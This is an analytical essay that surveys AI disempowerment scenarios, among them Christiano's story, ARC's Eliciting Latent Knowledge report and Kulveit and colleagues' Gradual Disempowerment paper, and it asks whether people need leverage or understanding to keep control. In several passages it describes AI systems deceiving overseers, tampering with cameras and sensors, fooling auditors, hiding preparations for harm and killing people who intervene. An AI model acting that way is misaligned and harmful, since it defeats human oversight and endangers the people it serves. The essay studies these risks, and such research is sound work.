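Meanwhile, the factories mostly make parts for other factories. Chief executives sound well informed because AI assistants write their talking points, and the officers in charge of the automated army don't understand it. People could still shut everything down and leave the factories idle while experts studied them. But a country that did this would become militarily irrelevant unless China did the same, and its own AI systems can show this with good forecasts. It would also give up beautiful new homes and great products to avoid a danger that nobody can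 identify.

People come to judge their safeguards by results too. When drones could be used to steal, kidnap and extort without a trace, new regulations make the attacks traceable and the cities stay safe. People know only that the regulations involve more cameras and some complicated bookkeeping. They can tell that their treaties work, more or less, because nobody is dying. They can also tell whether a proposed safeguard would make their country less competitive, but not how well it would work against a danger that hasn't appeared yet. This biases them strongly toward safeguards that keep their country competitive.

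For a while, AI watchdogs can explain why a development is dangerous, and people act on the explanation. Eventually looking for problems also becomes too sophisticated for people, and in Christiano's words, "we can't tell real scary stories from bogus scary stories". Some AI auditors always report that there is no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. People who take a factory apart find huge numbers of components and can't tell what they are for.

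At the end of the scenario, machines insert security flaws into the sensors, destroy some sensors, seize data centres and replace the training data with pictures of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and none of this appears in any report.

### Which loss comes first

| Stage | What people can judge | What stopping would take |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | Designs, arguments and results | Accepting the risk of falling behind China |
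| Judging by results | Results | The same, with more to give up |
| Hardened measures | Results, and what safeguards cost | An agreement with China, or military irrelevance |
| Monitoring beyond people | Only what they can see for themselves | Probably an agreement, with no credible warning to prompt it |
| Corrupted sensors | Almost nothing | No longer possible |

In Christiano's story, countries first start to lose the freedom to stop without the others. While people can still make sense of everything, American officials think that falling a few years behind China might make their country irrelevant. People then lose their understanding of how the systems work and, much later, their ability to check a warning. Christiano doesn't say exactly when a joint shutdown becomes impossible, but nothing in the story rules one out before the machines use force.

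Losing the ability to check warnings matters more than losing the ability to judge a factory design. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reported dangers are real. A good auditor confirms 99 of them and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the other 9,900, or 495. About one in six confirmed dangers is then real, which is enough to justify an investigation. If an auditor confirms everything or denies everything, the chance that a reported danger is real stays at one in a hundred, however many such auditors people hire.

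Judging by results also can't detect preparations for harm, because they have no harmful results yet. A factory secretly making weapons doesn't hurt anyone until somebody uses the weapons. People can see for themselves whether their streets are safe, so the machines couldn't hide widespread harm for long, but they can hide the preparations, which is all they need to do in the story.

The restoration test gives different answers at different stages. If people regained their understanding when the factories had become incomprehensible but monitoring still worked, America and China would both see where they were heading. That would give them a strong reason to stop together, and they already have treaties about lesser dangers. If they could stop without any military risk but understood no more, they probably wouldn't bother, because life is good and getting better. So lost understanding is a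 cause at this stage. Once the machines have corrupted the sensors and can kill anyone who intervenes, regaining understanding would come too late to help.

It is less clear whether people have passed the point of no return when they can no longer check warnings. They might still be able to stop everything as a precaution, without knowing which warnings are true. But they have no better reason to stop this year than last year, and each year they have more to lose by stopping. Christiano seems to think there would be little practical difference between losing the last good prompt to act and losing the means. In his story, the catastrophe doesn't surprise the experts, but by then they have no method for building better sensors.

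The story also depends on the strong assumption that no AI system can demonstrate a real threat in terms people would understand. Some system would presumably earn a large reward for exposing a plot against the cameras, and it might need only one simple experiment to convince people.

Christiano didn't present the story as his forecast. In it, the alignment problem is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected, and he guessed that the story was at the 10th to 20th percentile on each. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them being at least this extreme would be between 0.1 and 0.8 per cent, though a harder problem makes a worse outcome more likely. He doubted that society would be so unified, and also thought it likely that fraud and theft by AI systems would cause visible chaos much earlier.

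He guessed that the world would take between 3 and 30 years to go from somewhat strange to completely transformed, and he set the story near the fast end. He thought a slower transition would be significantly less scary, mostly because people would have more time to solve the problems. He also left out the work that people and AI assistants would be doing on alignment, and in effect assumed that it fails.

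### The vault and the camera

In December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. The report reduces the technical problem in the story to a simple example, in which an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of machinery that the owner doesn't know how to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the current camera view and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many such plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to the owner. Some of the plans that look good stop a thief, but others put a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera so that the video looks the same.

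The owner could install more cameras, as people do in Christiano's story. ARC's researchers approved of this but didn't want to rely on it, because it might fail against a sophisticated enough plan and they thought it dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own guard. They wanted to ask the system instead. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because somebody will have tampered with the camera, then information about the tampering must be somewhere in the predictor's calculations. The owner needs only a truthful answer to whether the diamond is still there, and doesn't have to understand how anyone stole it.

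Developers could add a "reporter", which has access to the predictor's calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They can train it only on cases where they know the right answer, such as clumsy plans by a weak AI. Two kinds of reporter would get all of these cases right. A direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when a plan would fool the person, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies them.

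ARC's researchers looked for training cases that only a direct translator would get right. For example, one person could tamper with the vault in a way that other people wouldn't notice, and then label the case truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get this case wrong. But a reporter that imitates a tireless observer, who checks for all hundred software flaws a human might think of, would get it right and still miss an attack based on physics no human knows.

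AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but Christiano and colleagues gave a reason people might fall behind even with honest and capable teachers. Developers train a predictor by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Acquiring knowledge this way may cost much less than any method that also explains the knowledge to people. For instance, training a system to predict how proteins fold could cost far less than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If so, a developer who insists on explanations will have to spend more than a rival who doesn't. The people in Christiano's story have superb AI tutors and are better educated than ever, but the automated economy still outpaces them, so they understand a shrinking share of what there is to understand.

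The argument shows that dishonest reporting is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. ARC rejected any training method that failed in even one conceivable case, because its researchers wanted one that would work however capable AI became. They found it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy cases would simply translate the predictor's inferences in hard cases too, since the predictor has already made those inferences.

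### Where the research stands in 2026

In 2021, ARC's researchers hoped to make significant progress within a year towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. By 2026, researchers had made more progress on understanding why it is hard. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest AI system as one that always gives the answer it considers most probable. They assume that developers reward answers that an evaluator judges to be right, and that nothing else in training favours one fully capable system over another.

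They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in a pattern a system can learn, every fully capable system ends up simulating the evaluator instead of being honest. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study seem to have made such mistakes, because they relied on simple tests that faulty programs could pass. A second theorem shows that even if the evaluator is never wrong during training, the result may still be a simulator, provided that the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside training. The theorem does not give a probability for this outcome.

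The theorems apply to training that depends only on how a system behaves, so a method that looks inside the system might succeed. Friedl and colleagues suggest trying to use interpretability for this, but they don't offer a solution. They also assume that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables. This sets aside what ARC considered a crucial part of the problem, which is that an AI system might predict the world very well using concepts that don't include "the diamond".

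Experiments give some reason for optimism. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing her gender. The most effective way to extract such secrets was to write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue. However, the researchers could check an auditor's guesses because they had planted the secrets themselves, and nobody in Christiano's story could make that check.

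*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probability a model states for an event with a belief that the researchers infer from many of its other responses. For the best models, the stated probability gives over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the inferred belief, though it is a much poorer summary for weak models. So capable models are fairly consistent, which makes their answers more useful. But a model that consistently simulated a human might also do well on this measure.

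Another proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), is to train a model under evaluators of varying quality, tell it which kind it faces, and then ask it to behave as it would under an ideal one. This would help if the model extrapolates correctly to an evaluator better than any it was trained under. That is hard for people to check, because they need the method when they can't reliably judge the model's behavior themselves.

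Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026. In his announcement, *returning to arc*, he estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In one way this could happen, which closely resembles his 2021 story, people can't tell AI assistants that have identified a real threat from those that are "crying wolf". He writes that even optimists about monitoring typically expect it to fail once people can neither trust their advisers nor recognise malicious behaviour when somebody points it out, and that nobody knows when this will happen.

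The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now hopes to find explanations of how a neural network produces its behaviour, and to use them to predict what it will do in situations unlike its training. An explanation might show, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Christiano thinks it very likely that these explanations exist, but more likely than not that finding them is much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. The work is still at an early stage. ARC has been running a public contest to improve its estimation methods for simple random networks, and is a long way from explaining a system that could run a factory.

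### Other accounts of the point of no return

In October 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to worry about is the day when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. This could come years before AI systems have any visible political control. These people's influence could also fade over several years rather than end on a single day, and it might already have begun to fade.

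He gave three examples, and only one depends on lost understanding. In that one, AI is still weak at everything except persuasion, but propaganda has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. In the other two, people may understand their situation perfectly. In one, a developer has a superhuman system safely contained and knows that it can't align it, but rivals will soon release their own and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. In the other, less capable systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing them down.

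The point of no return also depends on who is supposed to act and what they can do. A dozen researchers may have lost their chance to influence an industry that a legislature could still regulate. In Christiano's story, America loses the ability to stop alone without unacceptable losses long before America and China lose the ability to stop together. Referring to "the" point of no return is therefore misleading unless one specifies the remedy and how long it takes. If a treaty takes two years to negotiate, negotiations have to begin at least two years before the last day on which a shutdown would work.

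Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sees the danger in a society's declining ability to recover. She contrasts sudden, decisive catastrophes with accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely. Fabricated documents and messages are so convincing that neither public institutions nor friends can easily verify what they receive.

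Lost understanding is one of several stresses in this account, and it seems to do most damage by making the others harder to deal with. A government that can't tell which reports of a blackout are genuine will be slower to restore the power. Unlike in Christiano's story, there is plenty of visible trouble, but people can't see how close they are to collapse. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to say where the critical threshold lies, and her scenario is a thought experiment, so it can't show that recovery would be impossible. Later researchers have built formal models with such thresholds. Her account does suggest measuring how long recovery takes. A country that took two days to recover from a banking failure and nine days to recover from a similar one five years later would have reason to worry, even if it had recovered fully both times.

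Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, judge delegation by whether people can reverse it in practice. They do not consider it permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective rights to decide, alternatives to the systems they use, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. People may keep formal authority after they have lost real influence, so a law that allows a minister to switch off a system is weak evidence that people still have control.

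By this standard, the people in Christiano's story aren't permanently disempowered when they stop understanding their factories, because they can still leave the factories idle. Whether they are permanently disempowered once they can no longer check warnings depends on whether America and China could realistically agree to give up a prosperous economy without a specific danger that both believed in.

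## 2025: the Gradual Disempowerment paper puts human participation first

In Christiano's 2021 story, people live well almost to the end because their machines have learned to produce whatever looks good to people. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues proposed a more basic reason why economies, states and cultures look after people: none of them has ever been able to run without human participation. If that is the main reason, people could lose their influence as machines replace them, even if everybody understands what is happening.

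David Krueger, one of the paper's six authors, had written ARCHES with Critch. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) condensed the argument to eleven pages for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

### The six claims

The argument consists of six claims, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours also restates in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*:

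1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems rely on human labour and thinking.
3. If they come to rely on AI instead, they will serve human interests less well.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
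5. The systems influence one another, so when one of them stops serving people, others may follow.
6. If they all drift in this way, people could permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them, and in the extreme case humanity could die out.

The first claim is that societal systems have benefited humanity overall. 80,000 Hours concedes that these systems also produce wars and pollution, but points out that humanity has grown more numerous, richer and longer-lived under them.

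The fourth claim comes closest to Christiano's argument about proxies. A lender's sales staff may hesitate to push a ruinous loan on a pensioner, but software that maximises loan sales won't. But in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that people often reduce the gradual disempowerment argument to a retelling of Christiano's story about influence-seeking systems. The six claims don't require any AI system to seek influence, or people to be confused.

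None of the claims is about understanding, and neither is the ICML abstract or the summary in Kulveit's post. The summary says that civilisation serves people mostly because they are "extremely useful" to its various systems, and that these systems should be expected to serve people less once human thinking stops being useful.

Human thinking does appear in the second and third claims, but as a kind of work that societal systems need. Doing this work also gives people an understanding of those systems. A clerk who decides benefit claims supplies labour that the state depends on, and she learns which claims it refuses and why. If software replaces her, the state no longer needs her labour, and one fewer person knows how it treats claimants. The same replacement can cause both losses without either causing the other, which helps explain why people lose leverage and understanding together in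 so many of these scenarios.

### Explicit control and implicit alignment

People exercise explicit control when they deliberately try to influence a societal system, for example by voting or by refusing to buy a product. Implicit alignment is a system's tendency to serve people because it can't run without them, whether or not anyone steers it. For example, a government that needs tax revenue has a reason to keep its workers healthy, even if they never ask for hospitals. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has yet seen a society without it.

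*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that implicit alignment matters more than explicit control, mostly because explicit control depends on it. People can influence companies through their purchases only if they have money, which most of them get by working. Votes count only as long as officials honour the result, and officials have more reason to do so if they need the voters' taxes and cooperation.

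According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP in the United States and labour receives about 60 per cent, figures that overlap because people spend their wages. Suppose an economy's output is worth 100, workers earn 60 and spend all of it, and households spend another 10 from other sources. If automation cuts labour's share to 10 per cent and nothing replaces the lost wages, household spending falls from 70 per cent of the economy to 20 per cent. If the economy has meanwhile grown tenfold, households can still buy almost three times as much as before, but companies now produce four fifths of their output for other buyers. This is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if those other buyers bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford food and housing.

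The calculation leaves out owners and governments, who could replace the lost wages with dividends or benefits. Households would then spend as much as before, but only as long as someone else chose to keep paying them. Unlike workers, who can threaten to stop working, people on benefits have nothing comparable to withhold.

Culture has its own form of implicit alignment. According to the summary of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, cultural evolution has so far been limited to cultures that keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. Beliefs that ruin everyone who holds them die out. Machines that can produce and pass on ideas would remove that limit.

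None of these mechanisms requires people to understand the system that serves them. A government that relies on taxes benefits from healthy taxpayers whether or not they can follow the tax code. This fits Lindblom's view that nobody has to understand the whole of a society for it to work, but on Kulveit and colleagues' account, it was safe for people not to understand the economy only because it depended on them.

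Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment, though. The plantation economy of the American South depended on enslaved people, and plantation owners used violence to stop them from withholding their work. Implicit alignment seems to protect people mainly when they can refuse, leave or organise. People can also benefit from it without having control. A state may keep its population healthy for the sake of tax revenue but give them no say in how that revenue is spent. So losing implicit alignment would remove both a source of good treatment and much of the bargaining power behind explicit control, and a society could lose one of these before the other.

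### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI with today's rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil. A rentier state depends less on its citizens' taxes and labor than other states do, so it has less reason to educate them, listen to them or let them vote. If AI companies provided most of a government's revenue, its citizens would be in a similar position.

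The comparison helps separate leverage from understanding. Citizens of an oil state usually know where its money comes from, and many could name the families or officials who control the revenue, but they have nothing the government needs. A perfect account of the oil ministry's finances would give them grounds for a protest but no tax payments to withhold. If oil revenue disappeared and the government had to tax them, they could start bargaining at once, even if they knew very little about public finance.

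Political scientists still dispute how much oil weakens democracy. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil in 1969, and it remains one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue, which would be an argument for strengthening them before AI provides most of the revenue. But Norway also kept taxing its citizens heavily, so its government still depended on them for revenue.

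The comparison understates the danger in one respect. Even a very rich oil state needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who may not obey the ruler, but AI could eventually do their work. The comparison may also overstate the danger, because oil revenue often goes straight to the state, whereas a government would probably have to collect AI revenue from private companies. A government that needs those companies has a reason to listen to them, and people who own shares in them or buy from them might keep some indirect influence.

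### The passages about understanding

The six claims don't mention understanding, but Kulveit and colleagues return to it several times when describing how each societal system might change. They don't say in each case whether lost understanding would be a cause, a symptom or a point of no return. The restoration test suggests the following classification.

| What people can't understand | Most likely role | What would help |
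|---|---|---|
| AI labour that is too fast and complex to oversee | Cause, while owners can still give orders | Understanding |
| Markets beyond human comprehension | Mostly a symptom | Leverage |
| The systems that keep people like cattle | Symptom | Leverage |
| Culture that people can't follow | Hard to separate from lost leverage | Both |
| Law written for machines | Cause, while courts and votes still bind the state | Understanding |
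| Officials' decisions that only more AI can review | Possible point of no return | An independent check, and the power to act on it |

Speed and complexity cause different problems for the people who oversee AI labour. Suppose an insurer's software settles two million claims a day. A manager who rereads a random sample of 400 can estimate the share of wrong decisions to within about five percentage points, and the estimate would be just as accurate if the software settled twenty million. So people can keep track of common errors at almost any speed, but they would probably miss rare ones. If one claim in 100,000 involves a fraud large enough to bankrupt the insurer, a sample of 400 has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of including it. Complexity is worse, because sampling doesn't help a manager who can't tell whether a single decision is right.

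The insurer's owners could still replace the software if they understood that it was making bad decisions, so at this stage lost understanding is a cause of disempowerment. Competition may also lead the insurer to stop reviewing decisions before it has to, as it led the boards in the production web to stop meeting.

Understanding a market does little for people who no longer have much to spend in it. A full explanation of why land prices have tripled wouldn't help a family that can't afford the rent, though it might help a regulator who has authority over the market and needs to know which rule to change. So lost understanding can be a symptom of disempowerment for most people and a cause of it for the few who still have power, which is why the table says "mostly".

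In a bleak comparison, Kulveit and colleagues liken people to cattle, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". For cattle, the lack of influence clearly matters more, because a cow that understood the beef market would still be confined. The comparison is imperfect, since farmers feed cattle because they need them, and people in the most extreme versions of gradual disempowerment would have less to offer than cattle do. Cattle also show that being needed can give little protection to those who can't withhold what others need from them.

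Culture is the hardest case for the restoration test. People influence a culture by taking up its ideas, rejecting them, repeating them badly and making fun of them, all of which require some understanding. So if people regained their understanding of a culture made mostly by machines, they would also regain some influence over it. How much would depend on whether what the machines produced had to please people. Songs that companies sell to people do, but messages that software agents exchange to decide what to recommend or whom to trust may not.

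Law written for machines would leave people with formal rights that they couldn't use. Most citizens already can't read a tax statute, but they can hire a lawyer who can read it and explain to a judge why the tax office is wrong. They would lose that option if lawyers couldn't read the law either. As long as courts and elections still bind the government, an understandable version of the law would let people challenge it again.

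Officials' decisions might eventually become so complex that courts and auditors would need more AI to review them. This dependence could still be reversible, because a court could use AI from an independent developer and insist on evidence that the judge can check, such as two identical applicants who received different answers. It would become irreversible if all the available reviewers shared the flaws of the systems they review, as with the waterworks whose software every laboratory in the region also used.

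Most of these passages describe the extreme versions of each scenario, in which machines have already displaced people, but a few describe milder versions in which people remain prosperous. A loss of understanding that comes only after displacement can't have caused it. Most of the paper's evidence therefore suggests that people lose understanding because they no longer participate, though this loss can make their displacement harder to reverse.

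In the paper's conclusion, however, Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment may cause harms that people can't easily recognise in advance, and may undermine the usual ways of correcting course. This concerns an earlier stage, when people still have jobs, taxes and votes to bargain with. Ignorance is then a cause of disempowerment, as in one reading of the production web, because people who don't recognise the danger won't use their leverage in time. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would understand a gradual risk better as it unfolds. That seems likely for harms such as unemployment, which people notice when it happens to them, but less likely for a shift in who has influence while incomes are rising.

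The 80,000 Hours account gives two short examples that show how different these cases are. In one, a corporate board acts against its AI systems' advice and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. The directors may understand their position, but they can't use their authority without hurting the company. In the other, government officials find that they don't understand the AI systems running key services well enough to change them successfully. These officials have the authority, and an engineer who understood the systems might be all they need.

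### How the loss spreads

Kulveit reports that when he says automation might reduce people's economic power, sceptics often answer that the state will redistribute income. When he explains why the state might need its people less, they appeal to democratic institutions and culture, and when he raises doubts about culture, they return to the economy or the government. He calls this a shell game because they always place the protection in a system other than the one under discussion. He writes that each answer is reasonable by itself, but that the same decline in reliance on people affects all three systems at once.

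The risk that the economy, the state and culture all fail people depends on how closely their failures are connected. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and any one of them could make up for the failure of the other two. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is one in a thousand. If they always fail together from a single cause, it is one in ten. Real systems are presumably somewhere in between, and nobody has measured where. Kulveit's conversations show that people tend to think about the systems separately, but the conversations don't show how closely the systems are connected.

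Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways a failure in one system could cause failures in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers have a reason to lobby against laws that would stop them, and they can spend the profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to represent its citizens, and AI may give it more influence over what they think. The people who would have to resist then have less money, less say in government and more trouble organising.

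Other writers have extended this account. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a cascade in which economic losses leave people less able to fund political and cultural institutions, political losses leave them less able to regulate, and cultural losses erode the values that would make them resist. It concludes that measures confined to one system won't be enough. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it supports this with a single citation from 2014. It seems at least as plausible that the spiral begins in the economy, since companies can save money by replacing workers without anyone's values changing first.

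Jedlička points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The spread between systems depends partly on this assumption. If progress stalled for ten years with half of all jobs automated, people would still have some bargaining power from the other half, and time to use it.

Understanding matters in this account because people learn about each system largely through the others. Most voters learn what is happening to wages from government statistics and the news, and workers learn about new laws from newspapers or colleagues. If companies shape the news, voters may blame immigrants or their own laziness for a fall in wages that automation caused. They can still vote, but they may vote for a remedy that doesn't address automation. In this way, a cultural failure can keep anyone from trying to solve an economic problem that the state could have solved.

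*Policy myopia* adds that people may stop looking for problems where they most need to. An AI system that pursues a stated objective can seem more legitimate than an official who relies on personal judgement, especially in fields too complicated for anyone to check the decisions. People might then trust the system and give up their ability to verify what it does. But they sometimes resist decisions they can't check. When an algorithm set A-level grades in England in August 2020, students protested and the government abandoned it within days, though few of the protesters could have reconstructed its calculations. Each student, however, had a teacher's grade to compare with the algorithm's result. An unfair decision is much harder to recognise without such a comparison.

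Honest AI advisers might give people the understanding they lack, as Carl Shulman argued about the production web. Kulveit replies that this depends on whom the advisers serve. He expects the most capable systems to come from powerful companies and governments, and he expects weaker AI to have made those institutions less dependent on people by then. An adviser that is honest with the ministry that owns it won't necessarily tell a citizen how to challenge that ministry. Honest advisers could still be useful, since companies might sell them to anyone, but customers couldn't count on that once a company no longer needed their money.

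### Two proposals about understanding

Two of Kulveit and colleagues' policy proposals concern human comprehension. One is to track the complexity of legislation as an indicator of whether people are losing influence over the state. The other is to require AI systems to produce output that people can understand, so that people can continue to navigate fields such as law for themselves.

Most of the paper's other remedies protect human participation directly. In 80,000 Hours' list, only one of ten measures concerns keeping AI understandable. The others include human oversight of important decisions, a progressive tax on revenue from AI, stronger democratic processes and AI delegates to represent people's interests. Some of the ten, such as measuring how much influence people and AI have in each system, would also help people understand their situation, but not how AI systems work.

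Anyone can check a law's page count and cross-references, but these are poor measures of legislative complexity. Laws were growing longer well before AI could draft them, so a rise wouldn't prove that machines were displacing people. A fall could also mislead, because a parliament might pass a clear two-page statute that leaves every detail to an automated agency. A better indicator would test how well people understand the law. Each year, a group of practising lawyers working without AI could answer a hundred questions about new laws, such as whether a particular tenant may be evicted. If they answered 80 correctly one year and 55 five years later, something would be wrong even if the statutes had become shorter. The questions would have to cover rules made by automated agencies as well as statutes, and someone independent of those agencies would have to know the right answers.

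This indicator would warn of a loss while lawyers could still do something about it, but it doesn't measure how much leverage people have left. Citizens of an oil state with short, simple laws might score very well even if they had little leverage.

The requirement for understandable output would do more, because it would change what people can contest. But if a shipping company had to choose routes its managers could understand and a foreign competitor didn't, the competitor might take its customers. The requirement would be easier to keep for legislation, because a country has only one parliament and no rival can offer its citizens a faster one. A government could insist on readable laws long after it had stopped requiring readable shipping schedules, although it would still feel some pressure from countries whose automated regulators approve new factories within hours.

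Either proposal, like a warning about the production web, can achieve much only while people still have leverage, which here comes from the government's dependence on their taxes and work. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and firms to stop investing in human skills in anticipation of machines taking over, so the number of people able to read the law could fall before any machine replaces them.

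## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over understanding and bargaining power

Governments can pass laws that reserve some jobs for people, which protects their leverage, or that require AI systems to explain their decisions, which protects people's understanding. Governments may not manage both, so it matters whether people can keep control with only leverage or only understanding. Writers in 2025 and 2026 made good arguments for putting either one first.

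### The case for leverage

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cup of coffee, which countless strangers work to supply. They attribute this to the buyer's purchasing power and don't discuss whether she understands the supply chain. She almost certainly doesn't know, for example, how the roaster protects himself against a frost in Brazil, but the coffee arrives because everyone along the chain wants a share of her money.

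She does need to know a little, such as whether the coffee is good. She can taste that within seconds and go to the café next door if it is bad. Her money therefore influences taste and price much more than pesticide residues, which she can't judge and relies on food inspectors to check. People apparently don't need to know how a system works, as long as they or somebody they trust can judge what it delivers.

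Drago and Laine (2025) make the most direct case for the importance of bargaining power in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that once AI can do people's work, states and companies will no longer have an incentive to care about ordinary people. They compare this to governments that live on oil revenue, which can neglect their citizens however well those citizens understand their position.

Drago told the Limitless Podcast that the powerful may keep caring about people even after losing the incentive to. This is a sensible qualification, since many voters already support pensions for people who can do nothing for them in return. But people who depend on others' goodwill can't bargain if that goodwill ends.

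Drago and Laine expect the loss of leverage to begin at the bottom of large companies, in a process they call pyramid replacement. Companies that bought laptops in the 2000s still needed analysts to use them, but a company can give an AI system a task in plain English. In their example, set in 2030, a new system does any junior employee's task 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better. It costs $10,000 a year to do each employee's work, a saving of at least 80 per cent.

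In Drago and Laine's scenario, most companies would start by hiring fewer graduates, then none, without firing anyone. Later systems would replace junior staff and managers until only the top executives remained, and in a few companies the board would eventually replace them too. Drago and Laine admit that this last stage is their most speculative, because human chief executives might stay ahead for years in long-term planning, taste and local knowledge. They also expect regulation, unions and cautious managers to slow the process. But a company that has frozen hiring may welcome an analyst's resignation, and understanding its AI strategy won't make the analyst's threat to leave any stronger.

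*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that governments should tax AI now, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The urgency makes sense, but the paper expects governments to neglect their citizens because most of their revenue will come from taxing AI instead of workers, and a tax on AI would add to that revenue. The tax would protect people better if they had a right to the proceeds that later governments couldn't easily take away.

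### The case for comprehension

People also have to know what to use their leverage for. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a democracy that still holds elections, but whose representatives only ratify the recommendations of AI systems. Nobody suppresses the opposition, and voters can dismiss every representative, but neither the voters nor their new representatives understand the systems well enough to contest the recommendations.

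Suppose a country has 100 automated agencies, ten of which harm the people they serve. Voters can make the government replace ten agencies a year, and each replacement has a one in ten chance of being harmful. If voters can identify the harmful agencies, they replace all ten and end the year with an average of one. If they can't, and choose at random, they remove one harmful agency on average and install another, which leaves ten, the same as if they couldn't replace any.

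The outcome is worse if harmful agencies are good at staging success, as the factories and drones were in Christiano's 2021 story. Voters might then replace ten honest agencies that reported their own failures, and end the year with an average of eleven harmful ones. The calculation leaves out any reason agencies might have to treat people well without being forced to. If they needed people's work or money, fewer of them might start out harmful.

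Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's campaign as an example of companies influencing culture. From the 1950s, American cigarette companies publicly disputed the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Smokers could stop buying cigarettes, although addiction made that hard, but many didn't know how strong their reasons to stop were. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report gave them an authoritative answer. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 12 per cent in 2020. Taxes and smoking bans account for part of the fall, but voters would hardly have accepted those measures without knowing that smoking was dangerous, even though they didn't need to know how smoke causes a tumour.

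### Four combinations

| | With leverage | Without leverage |
|---|---|---|
| **With understanding** | The ban on chemicals that destroy ozone | The machine-breakers of 1811 and 1812 |
| **Without understanding** | Approval of a Starbucks promotion in South Korea | People kept like cattle, in Kulveit and colleagues' extreme scenario |

Chin and colleagues offer the ozone layer as a case in which humanity had control. Scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning it. Governments agreed to ban them, and the layer is gradually recovering. Very few people understood the chemistry, but governments had power over the manufacturers and believed the scientists who understood it.

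The English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 knew what the machines were doing to their livelihoods. But most of them had no vote, the law forbade them to form unions, and in 1812 Parliament made breaking a stocking frame punishable by death. Jedlička cites them, and the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, as evidence that people don't accept disruptive technology quietly. He also says that the direct effect of such resistance was often short-lived, so these cases support Drago and Laine at least as well as they support him. The workers were in much the same position as Underhill in Williamson's story, who sees how the humanoids are ruining him.

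In May 2026, according to Chin and colleagues, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" with a "Tank Day" on 18 May, the anniversary of the 1980 massacre in Gwangju. The company's internal investigation reportedly found that a generative AI tool had written the promotion's slogan, which many Koreans thought mocked the country's pro-democracy movement. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. They had the authority to stop the promotion but didn't notice any reason to. Reading the attachments might not have been enough, because someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

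Customers then boycotted the company, and its chief executive was out of a job. The customers didn't need to know that an AI tool was involved, let alone how it worked. They understood enough to see what was wrong with the promotion, and they had leverage because they could buy their coffee elsewhere.

The people kept like cattle are the only hypothetical case in the table. They might live comfortably as long as the systems happened to provide for them, but they would have no control.

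### Whether one can replace the other

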